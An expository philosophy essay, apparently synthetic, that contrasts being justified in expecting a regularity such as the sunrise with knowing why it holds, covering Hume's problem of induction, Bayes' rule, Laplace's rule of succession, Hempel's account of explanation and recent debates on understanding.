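# The map and the territory: being justified in expecting a regularity and knowing why it holds

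## Two questions about one regularity

The sun has risen every day in human memory, and almost everyone expects it to rise tomorrow. We can ask two different questions about this pattern. We answer "Why do you believe that the sun will rise tomorrow?" by citing evidence for the belief, most obviously the long record of past sunrises. We answer "Why does the sun rise?" by explaining that the earth turns on its axis, so each place on its surface comes to face the sun about once a day. A Babylonian farmer had excellent grounds for expecting the dawn but did not know what causes it.

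Our grounds for expecting the dawn are a topic in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. What brings the dawn about is a topic in natural science and, once science has reached its most general laws, in metaphysics, which studies what those laws are and whether anything underlies them. People use "why" to ask both for reasons to believe something (evidential reasons) and for reasons why it is so (explanatory reasons), so it is easy to answer one question while seeming to answer the other.

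Bertrand Russell's chapter *On Induction* (1912) shows how an ordinary conversation can slide from one question to the other. Asked why we believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, we reply that it always has. If pressed, we appeal to the laws of motion. The earth is a freely rotating body, such bodies keep turning unless something outside interferes, and nothing will interfere before tomorrow. This explains the sunrise, but if someone wanted grounds for expecting it, the reply only moves their doubt to the laws of motion, because our only reason for thinking that those laws will hold tomorrow is that they have held so far. Russell allows that the laws have far more evidence behind them than the sunrise does, since the sunrise is only one of countless cases of their operation, but that evidence is still a record of the past.

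### The map and the territory

A familiar image for the difference comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who developed a theory of language in the United States. His paper *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics*, which he read to the American Mathematical Society on 28 December 1931, contains the sentence "A map is not the territory". Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east. If a map shows them in the order Dresden, Paris, Warsaw, a traveller who relies on it will waste effort and may come to harm. Korzybski attributed the fault to the map's structure, by which he meant relations and order. A correct map shows Dresden between the other two cities, as it is in Europe.

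When he repeated the example in his 1933 book *Science and Sanity*, he added that a map is useful because, "if correct, it has a similar structure to the territory". *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a map historian's essay on the blog Mapping as Process, traces how popularisers, starting with the English professor S. I. Hayakawa in 1939, dropped this point and kept only the warning that maps and territories differ. The dropped point is essential here because every map, reliable or misleading, differs from its territory, so the warning alone gives no reason to prefer one map to another.

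Korzybski was thinking mainly of language. In the wider use the image has since acquired, the map is a person's beliefs or models, which can represent the world rightly or wrongly, and the territory is the world itself, which is as it is whatever anyone believes.

A map can be entirely accurate without explaining why the territory is the way it is. Korzybski's corrected map puts Dresden in the right place but doesn't show why people built a city on that stretch of the Elbe. An almanac can list next year's sunrises to the minute without including the earth's rotation. A representation only has to match what it represents to be true, and it can do that without including the causes. People can also put explanations on their maps. "The sun rises because the earth turns" is one more belief, which may be true or false and needs its own grounds. The earth's rotation itself is part of the territory,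 and it produced sunrises for billions of years before anyone had beliefs about it.

### Regularity, belief, justification and credence

A regularity is a pattern that holds across cases, such as the sun rising every day or bread nourishing those who eat it. Some regularities have exceptions. Unsupported bodies fall, for example, but balloons rise. Russell describes science as the search for rules that also cover such exceptions, as the laws of motion and gravitation account for both the falling stone and the rising balloon. The daily sunrise could fail too. If a large enough body struck the earth tonight and stopped its rotation, the sun would not rise tomorrow, even though the laws of motion still held.

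On the common account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification*, a belief is justified when the person who holds it has good reasons for it. A man who thinks the sky is blue because his horoscope told him so has a true belief without justification. Most philosophers now accept that people can also have justification for false beliefs. Physicists of the late eighteenth century had strong arguments for Newton's physics and the agreement of all their colleagues, so it is plausible that they were right to believe it, even though Einstein later showed that it was false. On this account, whether a belief is reasonable depends on what the believer has to go on, while its truth depends on the territory.

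The justification of an expectation is different from its cause. Expectations have causes, as other events do, and the usual cause is repetition. Russell points out that a horse that has often taken a certain road resists a driver who tries to take it another way, and that domestic animals look for food when they see whoever feeds them. In his best-known example, a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Habit makes animals and people expect the sun to rise, but the question is whether our expectation is any better justified than the chicken's expectation of food.

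Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability, so a person who is 80 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain and ought to have 0.2 in its absence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates what can go wrong when someone's confidence breaks these rules. Suppose she has a confidence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, which add up to more than 1, and bets accordingly. She will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. She has then spent $105 and will collect $100 either way. Critics object that this is a practical reason to follow the rules and has little to do with truth, and some defenders of the rules have turned instead to arguments about accuracy.

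### Hume's argument

David Hume gave the classic reason for doubting that past experience justifies any expectation. He first stated it in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He restated it more briefly in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, from the *Enquiry* (1748), where the sunrise is one of his examples. The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* helps to set out his argument in five steps.

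1. Any inference from observed cases to an unobserved one assumes that nature is uniform, in the sense that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. Past sunrises bear on tomorrow only if tomorrow is like the past.
2. An argument for this assumption would have to proceed either by pure reasoning, without any appeal to observation, or from experience.
3. Pure reasoning can prove only what nobody could deny without contradiction. But there is no contradiction in the thought that the course of nature may change. One can conceive clearly of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, yet tastes of salt or burns like fire.
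4. Reasoning from experience already assumes that nature is uniform. To argue that nature will go on being uniform because it always has been is to go in a circle.
5. So no argument supports the assumption, and no chain of reasoning leads from the past sunrises to tomorrow's.

People new to this argument often object to the fourth step. They say we do have experience of the future resembling the past, because yesterday was once the future and it turned out as expected. Russell answers that this is experience of past futures, while the doubt was about future futures, and extending the experience to those requires the disputed assumption again. He also notes that the problem doesn't depend on time. A geologist who applies today's laws to rocks that formed before there were any observers makes the same assumption.

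The third step is more vulnerable. Because we can conceive of a morning without a sunrise, pure reasoning cannot prove that the sunrise is certain. This leaves open whether pure reasoning can prove it *probable*, and many replies to Hume, including some Bayesian ones, try to show that it can. Questioning the first step has been less fruitful. Some philosophers doubt that every such inference rests on one principle of uniformity, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can restate the problem without the principle by asking what argument leads from the loaves that have nourished us to the next loaf.

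To conclude from the fifth step that nobody is justified in expecting the sunrise, one must add that a belief is justified only if some chain of reasoning supports it. Don Garrett and David Owen deny that Hume added this. They read him as making a psychological claim, that the human mind does not arrive at its expectations by reasoning. Hume certainly believed this. His own account was that custom, or habit, leads the mind from flame to the expectation of heat, and he remarked that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. He wrote that he was quite satisfied as an agent, and wanted to learn the foundation of the inference only as a philosopher. Most readers have nevertheless taken him for a sceptic about justification. Russell felt the force of the sceptical reading, and wrote in 1946 that if Hume's problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between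 sanity and insanity".

On either reading, the argument is about what a person may infer, or does infer, from what she has observed. It contains no premise about what has kept nature uniform up to now. Hume is willing to grant that nature has been perfectly regular so far, and he denies only that this regularity by itself proves anything about the future.

Hume also had an opinion about the source of the regularity, which he supported separately. He thought that our senses inform us of the colour, weight and consistency of bread, but that neither the senses nor reason can tell us what makes it able to nourish a human body. Scientists can trace many particular effects back to a few general causes, such as elasticity, gravity, the cohesion of bodies and the communication of motion by impact, but he thought the causes of those general causes were "totally shut up from human curiosity and enquiry".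 In the *Treatise* he wrote, "We cannot penetrate into the reason of the conjunction." A philosopher could reject this pessimism, and hold that we know a good deal about why planets keep to their orbits, without finding any fault in the five steps. Somebody could also discover a flaw in the fourth step while knowing nothing about what holds the planets there.

### Bayes' rule

The gap in the third step makes it worth knowing how probabilities respond to evidence. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, is a theorem of probability that relates a person's credence in a hypothesis before some evidence comes in to the credence she should have afterwards. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines them, are its probability divided by the probability that it is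 false, so odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a credence of one fifth. The credence a hypothesis has before the evidence is its prior, and the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence is its likelihood. The rule is then

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

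Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) illustrates the arithmetic with a medical example. In some population there is one sick person for every four healthy ones, so before any test the odds that a patient is sick are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy. A positive result is therefore three times as probable if the patient is sick, so it triples the odds to 3 to 4. The doctor's credence that the patient is sick rises from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent, and the doctor should still think the patient slightly more likely to be well than sick. If the two tests err independently, a second positive result would bring the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent.

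Only the map changes in this example. The patient was sick or healthy from the start, and the doctor's credence rose because the doctor learned something. But the doctor hasn't learned why the patient is sick, if the patient is. Infection and poisoning would be equally good candidates for the cause if they led to positive results equally often.

Bayes' rule is mathematics, and using it involves no circular appeal to past experience. But it tells a person how to revise her credences, not which ones to start with, and with some priors even a hundred black ravens in a row give no reason to expect the next one to be black. Philosophers who want to answer Hume's challenge this way therefore need an account of rational expectation that says which starting credences are reasonable, perhaps higher ones for simpler hypotheses, and what experience can then justify us in expecting. Accounts of what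 sustains regularities answer the other question, why the sun rises at all and keeps rising. Some philosophers appeal to laws of nature or to lasting objects outside the mind, while others hold that nothing sustains the pattern of events and that a law is only a good summary of it.

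## Believing that something is so and knowing why

Stars twinkle, while the planets shine with a steady light. Aristotle, in *Posterior Analytics*, a treatise on proof and scientific knowledge from the fourth century BC, built two short arguments on this observation:

- The planets do not twinkle, and whatever does not twinkle is near, so the planets are near.
- The planets are near, and whatever is near does not twinkle, so the planets do not twinkle.

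Both arguments are valid, and Aristotle accepted the premises of both. An observer who has no idea how far away the planets are can work out that they are near from their steady light. But the planets shine steadily because they are near, not the other way round, so only the argument that starts from their nearness gives the reason why its conclusion is true. Aristotle called the argument from steady light a deduction of the fact, and the argument from nearness a deduction of the reason why. Modern astronomers broadly agree that the planets shine steadily because they are near. Moving air bends light on its way to us, and a star flickers because it is so distant that it appears as a point. A planet is near enough to appear as a tiny disc, and the flickers from different parts of the disc average out.

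Aristotle gives a similar example about the moon. We can prove that the moon is a sphere from the way its bright part grows during the month, but the bright part grows that way because the moon is a sphere. He noticed that when an effect is more familiar to us than its cause, people easily prove the fact and stop there. Occasionally one observation shows both that something is so and why. On earth, we first find out that the moon is in eclipse and then look for the reason. Someone standing on the moon would see the earth blocking the sunlight, and would learn at once that there was an eclipse and why.

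### Evidential and explanatory reasons

An evidential reason for a claim is a fact that supports believing it, given whatever else the believer knows. Learning such a fact should raise her confidence in the claim. An explanatory reason for a claim is a fact that explains why the claim is true. The steady light of the planets is an evidential reason to think they are near, and their nearness is an explanatory reason for their steady light.

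Whether something counts as evidence depends on what a person already knows. Someone who has never learned how twinkling varies with distance can infer nothing about distance from a steady light. But the planets' light was steady because they were near, even before there was anyone to look at them. People can also have respectable evidence for something false, as they did for Newton's physics and for the idea that the sun goes round the earth, but there can be no reason why something false is so.

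The philosopher of science Carl Hempel drew a similar distinction between why-questions in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). Someone who asks why the planets move in ellipses already accepts that they do and wants an explanation. Hempel called this an explanation-seeking question. If a forecaster announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and a listener asks "Why should this be so?", the listener has not yet accepted the forecast and wants grounds for it. Hempel called this a reason-seeking or epistemic question, and recommended rewording it as "What reasons are there for believing that *p*?" to prevent confusion.

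People can have excellent evidence for a regularity that they cannot explain. Hempel's best example comes from Galileo's dialogue on two new sciences, in which one of the speakers, Sagredo, has heard from gunners that a cannon throws its shot farthest when the barrel points up at 45 degrees. Sagredo believes them, but says that understanding why this happens is worth far more than the gunners' word or even repeated trials. Galileo's theory of projectiles supplies the reason. In modern notation, and ignoring the resistance of the air, a shot fired over level ground travels a distance

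*R* = (*v*² / *g*) × sin 2θ,

where *v* is the speed at which it leaves the barrel, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the barrel. The sine is greatest when 2θ is 90 degrees, so the range is greatest at 45. Anyone who has the formula can also work out something that the gunners had not reported. Because the sines of 80 and 100 degrees are equal, barrels set at 40 and 50 degrees should throw equally far, and so should any other pair equally above and below 45. Galileo drew this consequence himself and remarked that perhaps nobody had ever observed it.

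### Why a proof may fail to explain

Hempel thought that in one large class of cases, to explain something is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. He called this deductive-nomological explanation. One of his examples came from John Dewey, who was washing glasses in hot suds. When Dewey stood them upside down, he noticed soap bubbles swelling from under the rims, because the cool air inside was warming and expanding. The gas laws, together with facts about the temperature of the glass and the film of soapy water, imply that bubbles will form. According to Hempel, we understand why they formed because the laws and facts show that they were to be expected.

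On Hempel's account, anyone who can fully explain an event also has, in principle, an argument that it would happen. He held that every adequate answer to the question of why something is so is also a potential answer to the question of why we should believe it is so. He did not think the reverse holds in general. For example, measurements can strongly support the claim that the electrical resistance of metals increases with temperature without explaining why it does.

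The barometer is a standard example of the difference between having good reason to expect something and knowing why it happens. A storm often follows a sharp fall in the barometer, so the fall is a good reason to expect one. But the fall does not cause the storm, and holding up the mercury would not prevent it. Hempel tells how Evangelista Torricelli explained what supports the mercury. Pumps could raise water only about 34 feet, and Torricelli supposed that the weight of the surrounding air pushed it up that far. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury a little under two and a half feet high, and it did. A few years later Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a column of mercury up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France, and found that it grew shorter as the amount of air above him decreased. A falling barometer therefore registers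 falling air pressure, which is part of how storms develop, so the reading and the storm have a common cause. A forecaster who already knew the pressure exactly would learn nothing more about the storm from the reading.

Hempel considered a similar case from medicine. Koplik spots, small whitish marks inside the cheeks, appear early in measles, before the high fever. If the fever always follows the spots, a doctor can use that apparent law to deduce from a patient's spots that she will have a fever, but the spots are not why she gets it. Hempel replied that the generalisation may not be a true law, since injecting a little of the virus locally might produce spots without the disease. The same reply works for the barometer, because carrying one up a hill shortens its mercury column even in fine weather.

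The flagpole example, usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, is harder to dismiss. A 10-metre pole stands on level ground when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of 30 degrees, or about 17.3 metres. This explains the length of the shadow. But one can also multiply the shadow's length by the same tangent and deduce that the pole is 10 metres high. That is a sound way to find out how tall the pole is, but it doesn't explain why it is that tall. To learn that, one would have to ask the people who put it up. Hempel's reply about the measles spots doesn't help here, because both deductions use the same law, and whatever disqualifies the law in one disqualifies it in the other. Deduction from laws is therefore not enough for explanation.

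The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes Jaegwon Kim's diagnosis of the problem with Hempel's account of explanation. Hempel's account makes explaining a matter of arranging sentences that one already accepts, so explanation takes place entirely on the knower's side. One can deduce the length of a pole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but in the world the shadow depends on the pole and not the reverse. Kim concluded that when we understand something, we grasp a relation between the things themselves. John Greco adds that we usually grasp such relations by means of a representation. For example, a visitor who uses a map of midtown Manhattan comes to understand the layout of the streets themselves.

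In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that its direction depends on the interests of the person who asks. He tells a story in which a shadow seems to explain a tower. A nobleman killed the maid he loved and built a tower on the spot, just high enough for its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first told her of his love. Somebody who asks why the tower is so high gets an answer about its shadow. But the builder chose the height because of a plan he had before the tower existed. The shadow came after the tower and did not cause its height. Van Fraassen is right that the questioner's interests help settle which cause is worth mentioning, but his story does not show that they can turn an effect into a cause.

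### A circle that does no harm

The two kinds of reason often run in opposite directions between the same two facts, as they do with the planets, and this can look like arguing in a circle. Peter Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, gives the example of a galaxy moving away from us. Each chemical element in a galaxy emits or absorbs light at characteristic wavelengths, and when the galaxy recedes, the whole pattern shifts towards the red end of the spectrum. If a hydrogen line that normally lies at 656.3 nanometres appears at 662.9, the shift is one per cent, and an astronomer infers that the galaxy is receding at about one per cent of the speed of light. The recession explains the red shift, which is an essential part of the evidence for the recession.

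The astronomer infers the recession from the red shift, but she believes in the red shift because she measured it, so her reasoning is not a vicious circle. If a colleague suspected a fault in the instrument, she could not reassure him by citing the recession. Once they both accept the shift, she can cite the recession to explain it. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, and pointed out that an explanation does not have to prove the thing it explains, since the person asking already takes that for granted.

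Self-evidencing explanations are common. Lipton finds a disembowelled teddy bear on the living-room floor and concludes that his dog has misbehaved again, although the mess is his only direct evidence. Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence well. The evidence for a self-evidencing explanation may be weak or strong. In Hempel's example, astronomers explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the presence of hydrogen, helium and calcium in its atmosphere. The lines may be the only evidence for those elements in that star, but they are very strong evidence if well-established theory implies that such lines appear only when the elements are present. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then high.

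The same distinction helps with an objection to Hempel's claim that an explanation always shows that an event was to be expected. Paresis, a disease of the brain, develops only in people who have had syphilis, and in few of them. Michael Scriven argued that a patient's syphilis explains his paresis, even though anyone who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted that he would not develop paresis. Hempel answered that a condition may be necessary for an event without explaining it. For example, only people with tickets can win the Irish sweepstakes, but we do not explain a man's win by saying that he bought a ticket.

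Each of them is right about a different comparison. The infection explains why this patient has paresis while his brother, who never had syphilis, does not, even though it never made the illness likely. It doesn't explain why he has paresis while another man with syphilis has stayed well. Hempel suggested how one might fill this gap, using the parallel case of skin cancer after strong ultraviolet light. Perhaps only some people are sensitive to the radiation. When an exposed person develops cancer, this is evidence that she is sensitive, and her sensitivity together with the exposure explains the cancer. But "sensitive" may mean only "got cancer when exposed", in which case it explains very little. Hempel's answer was that researchers might one day find an independent test for sensitivity, which would also allow them to predict the cancer.

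### What we gain by knowing why

Lipton raises three objections to the view that understanding why something happened is just having a good reason to believe that it happened, which would leave only one kind of why-question. First, a trustworthy computer technician who reports that your hard disc is badly fragmented gives you an excellent reason to believe it without telling you why it is so. Second, on this view the galaxy's recession could not explain the shift in its light, because that shift is our evidence for the recession. The third objection concerns the chain of questions that children like to ask, in which every answer prompts another "why?".

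The moon always keeps the same face towards us because it takes as long to spin once on its axis as it does to go once round the earth. That is a good explanation even for someone who has no idea why the two periods are equal. Justification requires more, because on at least one ordinary understanding of a reason for belief, a claim that we have no reason to accept cannot give us a reason to accept anything else. When Russell's speaker defended the belief that the sun will rise by citing the laws of motion, it was therefore fair to ask what supported the laws. But the earth's rotation explains the sunrise whether or not anyone can say why the earth rotates. So even if Hume was right that we cannot discover the ultimate causes of things, it would not follow that we can explain nothing.

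Lipton prefers the view that to explain something is to give information about its causes. This view allows for the technician's report, the moon and the galaxy, because we can know that something happened without knowing its cause, know its cause without knowing the cause of that cause, and learn of a cause from its effect. He admits that the view needs some additions. Not every cause is worth citing, and a student who blames a late essay on the Big Bang has not usefully explained it. Some explanations also seem to involve no causes. If we throw a bundle of spinning sticks into the air and photograph them as they fall, more will be close to horizontal than to vertical, because a stick can be horizontal in many more ways. This explains the regularity by a fact of geometry, which is not a cause. For such reasons, many philosophers prefer to speak of dependence, and count causation as one kind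 of it.

### Is understanding more than knowledge?

Stephen Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, reports that philosophers of science mostly take understanding to be a kind of knowledge, and quotes Lipton's description of it as "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Many epistemologists disagree, and they have argued most over a case from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and the owner tells his young son this when the boy asks why. The boy trusts his father, so he now knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, but he has no conception of how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

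Pritchard thinks that someone who understands must also be able to give a sound account of how the cause led to the effect. A person who learns on good authority that the moon's gravity causes the tides will keep asking questions until she has such an account, which suggests to him that knowledge of the cause isn't what she was after. Alison Hills describes this ability in more detail, as a control of the ideas involved that lets a person draw conclusions from the connection between cause and effect and make similar inferences elsewhere. On such views, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Skills are hard to pass on just by telling people things, which would explain why the father's answer was not enough.

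Paulina Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, defends the opposite view, that a person understands why something is so exactly when she knows why it is so. She grants that the father and son differ, but attributes this to how much they know. The father knows that worn insulation can produce sparks, and that a heater or a cigarette can start a fire, so when he hears "faulty wiring" he can rule out several alternatives. His son can rule out very little. If the son has no idea what faulty wiring is, Sliwa doubts that he even knows that it burned the house down. He knows only that something adults call by that name did. If he does know the cause, she credits him with some understanding, though less than his father has. This view fits the fact that people learn to understand things from textbooks and lectures.

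Sliwa also resists an argument that people can understand without knowing. Hills imagines a pupil who happens to receive the one accurate copy in a batch of faulty history books, and learns from it that Stalin was evil because he killed millions. Hills says the pupil was too lucky to know this but still understands it. Sliwa answers that this kind of luck is common. A detective may notice the decisive clue only because a spider ran across it, and we would still say that she knows who the murderer is. It also sounds contradictory to say that someone understands why a drug works but does not know why it works. Grimm reaches a similar conclusion by varying how lucky the reader is. When her belief becomes too much of a fluke to count as knowledge, it also stops looking like understanding.

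Grimm accepts that understanding is knowledge, but agrees with Pritchard and Hills that it takes more than accepting a claim. When the gauges in his car die, his mechanic says that the ignition switch is bad, and he has every reason to believe her without seeing how a bad switch could make the gauges fail. A student can likewise accept on her teacher's word that a theorem depends on a certain step in the proof, accept every explanation of that step, and still not see how the theorem follows. Grimm suggests that she lacks the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. He compares this with arithmetic. Someone who accepts on authority that 2 + 2 = 4 knows it but does not see that it must be so, and we regard seeing it as a richer way of knowing the same truth.

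Insa Lawler, in *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, takes a position between Sliwa and Pritchard. To know why something is so, it is enough to know that it depends on some particular thing. To understand why, one must also have information about the facts or principles that connect it to that thing. Lawler borrows a test from Bradford Skow. When someone says "Suzy threw a rock because Billy has been ignoring her", we can reply, "What does that have to do with it?" Someone who understands why can answer, but someone who merely knows why may not be able to. Suppose the boy in Pritchard's story has a rough idea of what faulty wiring is and knows that it can start fires in several ways, but not which of them happened in his house. Lawler holds that he knows why the house burned down, since it would be odd to say that he knows the cause but not why it happened. But Lawler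 calls his knowledge shallow because he doesn't know how the wiring started the fire.

Lawler objects that Grimm asks too much in requiring someone who only knows why to be able to answer what-if questions. Many people know that the financial crisis of 2007–2008 happened partly because a housing bubble burst, but could not say how the crisis would have gone if the bubble had been smaller. Lawler also denies that understanding is always something each person must achieve alone. If someone tells you that chopped onions release an irritant gas that makes the eyes water, you learn the connection by listening.

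Whether the boy understands a little or not at all is probably a question about the word "understand", and the cases on both sides rely on what sounds right to the reader. Grimm's example of the proof matters more, since it suggests that a person could have all the connecting information and still not see the connection. Lawler's account doesn't settle whether this is possible. But it usefully identifies the gain as a fact one can state about how one thing depends on another, which is what we need in the case of a regularity.

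### Asking why a regularity holds

Someone who asks "Why does the sun rise every day?" wants an explanatory reason, in this case a fact about the earth. More evidence that the sun rises every day would not help, because the question already assumes that it does. The answer is not anyone's ability either, though understanding it may take ability.

Someone who learns from a reliable astronomer that the sun rises because the earth turns knows why it rises, but her knowledge is shallow. If the astronomer then explains how the turning brings each place into the light, she can see why dawn comes later in places farther west. She can also see where the daily sunrise should fail, which the bare statement that the earth turns would not have told her. The earth's axis is tilted, so in summer the turning never carries a place near the pole out of the light, and for weeks there is no sunrise there.

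A regularity covers past cases, future cases and cases that nobody will ever observe, so explaining why it holds means explaining why all of these come out alike. This requires Lawler's stronger sense, which includes the connection as well as the dependence. The gunners could have learned, correctly, that their shots fall as they do because of gravity. Galileo's theory also showed how gravity, acting on every shot in the same way, makes 45 degrees the best angle for all of them. The same standard applies when a philosopher asks why there are any regularities in nature. A philosopher who answers "Because there are laws of nature" has named something on which the regularities may depend, but hasn't explained how a law is connected to the events that conform to it.

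## What past experience justifies by itself

Suppose a man has counted 10,000 sunrises, one a day for just over 27 years, and knows nothing else about the sun. He has no explanatory reasons to expect another sunrise. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to calculate how confident such a man should be that the sun will rise again.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace treated each morning like a toss of a coin that may be biased. In his model, the sun has the same chance, θ, of rising every day, and the result on one day doesn't influence the others. An observer who doesn't know θ starts by spreading his credence evenly over all the values from 0 to 1. Laplace defended this even spread by what we now call the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,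 Bayes had earlier made the same choice for a different reason, namely that it makes every possible number of successes in a series of trials equally probable beforehand.

The next step is to find how probable a run of *n* sunrises was before the man saw any of them. If he knew θ, the answer would be θ multiplied by itself *n* times. Since he doesn't, he averages over all the values θ might have:

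∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1 / (*n* + 1).

We can get the same result without calculus. Suppose someone picks a number θ at random between 0 and 1 and then picks another each day, and the sun rises whenever the day's number is smaller than θ. The sun rises on all *n* days only if θ is the largest of the *n* + 1 numbers, and each is equally likely to be the largest.

By the same reasoning, the probability of a run of *n* + 1 sunrises is 1/(*n* + 2). To find how probable one more sunrise is after *n* of them, we divide the second probability by the first:

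P(next sunrise, given *n* so far) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is the rule of succession. It gives a probability of 1/2 before the first sunrise, 2/3 after one, and 10,001/10,002, or about 0.9999, after 10,000. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 on the next sunrise. The third step of Hume's argument left open whether pure reasoning could show that a sunrise is probable, and the rule seems to show that it can.

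The rule gives much lower probabilities for longer stretches. After *n* sunrises, the probability that the sun rises on every one of the next *m* days is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For a man who has seen 10,000 sunrises, the probability for the next 10,000 days is 10,001/20,001, just over one half. He should be almost certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, but think it about as likely as not that it will fail to rise at least once in the next 27 years. As *m* grows without limit, the probability approaches zero, so his credence that the sun will always rise is zero, as it was before he saw any sunrises, and it will stay zero however many he sees.

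John Maynard Keynes thought that the rule of succession contradicted itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, he objected that the reasoning starts by supposing that the probability of a sunrise is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but ends by implying that it is 1/2 before any observations. But these are probabilities of different things. The unknown probability is the chance θ, which is supposed to be a feature of the territory. The figure of 1/2 is an observer's credence in the next sunrise, which comes from averaging over the possible chances. Someone can be half confident that the next ball from an urn will be white without believing that half of the balls are white.

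### Giving some credence to "always"

The zero probability that the sun always rises comes from the prior. The man has spread his credence evenly over infinitely many values of θ, so no single value gets any, including θ = 1, at which the sun always rises. Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis by multiplying its odds, so odds of zero stay at zero. Cromwell's rule is to avoid giving any factual hypothesis a prior of 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change its probability. Laplace's uniform prior breaks this rule for the hypothesis that the sun always rises.

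Harold Jeffreys, an English geophysicist and statistician, proposed a repair in 1939. He put half of the prior credence on θ = 1 and spread the other half evenly as before (Costa, 2025, *From Hume to Jaynes*). The share on θ = 1 need not be that large. The man could start with a credence of only 0.01 that the sun always rises and give the remaining 0.99 to Laplace's model.

1. If the sun always rises, the probability of 10,000 sunrises in a row is 1.
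2. On Laplace's model, the probability of the same run is 1/10,001.
3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10,001 in favour of "always".
4. The prior odds were 1 to 99, so the new odds are 10,001 to 99, or about 101 to 1.

His credence in "always" is now about 0.99. It reached one half after only 98 sunrises. The size of the lump makes a large difference to someone with a record of this length:

| Prior credence in "always" | Credence in "always" after 10,000 sunrises | Credence in a sunrise on each of the next 10,000 days |
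|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

Four people with these priors would all be at least 0.9999 confident that the sun will rise tomorrow. But two of them would be practically certain that it always rises, one would think this very unlikely, and one would give it no credence at all. The person who thought it very unlikely would reach a credence of one half after about a million days, but no number of sunrises could raise the credence of the person who started with none. So whether someone with this record comes to believe in a law depends on their prior. Costa remarks that Jeffreys's proposal "solves the arithmetic but not the logic", since the data don't determine how big the lump should be.

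The "law" here is the hypothesis that θ equals 1, which means only that the sun rises every day without exception. Someone can be 99 per cent confident of it and know nothing about what makes the sun rise.

The calculation also compared "always" only with Laplace's model, but many other hypotheses fit the record perfectly, such as that the sun rises 10,000 times and never again. This hypothesis too gives the run a probability of 1, so the sunrises raise the odds of both by the same factor and do not favour one over the other. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Karl Popper. Suppose scientists look at swans only in Raleigh, North Carolina, and all the swans they see are white. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that swans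 are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. However many white swans the scientists see there, the hypothesis they thought more probable at the start will stay ahead by the same ratio.

Popper called this result "shattering". It matters less when the hypotheses disagree about something we can check. We could settle the question about the swans by visiting a pond outside Raleigh. Popper's more serious example was Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation, which he thought fit the evidence available in 1917 equally well. Two years later, astronomers at a solar eclipse measured how far the sun bends starlight, which the two theories predict differently. But we can't check now whether the sun will rise next week.

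Waiting for more sunrises does not remove the difficulty either. *Justifying Induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that one more sunrise must raise our credence that the sun will rise on each of the next 10,000 days. A commenter objected that it equally raises our credence that the sun will rise tomorrow and then never again. The poster replied that a second sunrise would refute that hypothesis. It would, but it would not refute the hypothesis that the sun stops rising after the second sunrise, and the same problem recurs on each later day. Most people would say that a lasting pattern is simpler than one that stops tonight and so deserves a higher prior, but that preference needs its own defence.

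### The same draws, opposite lessons

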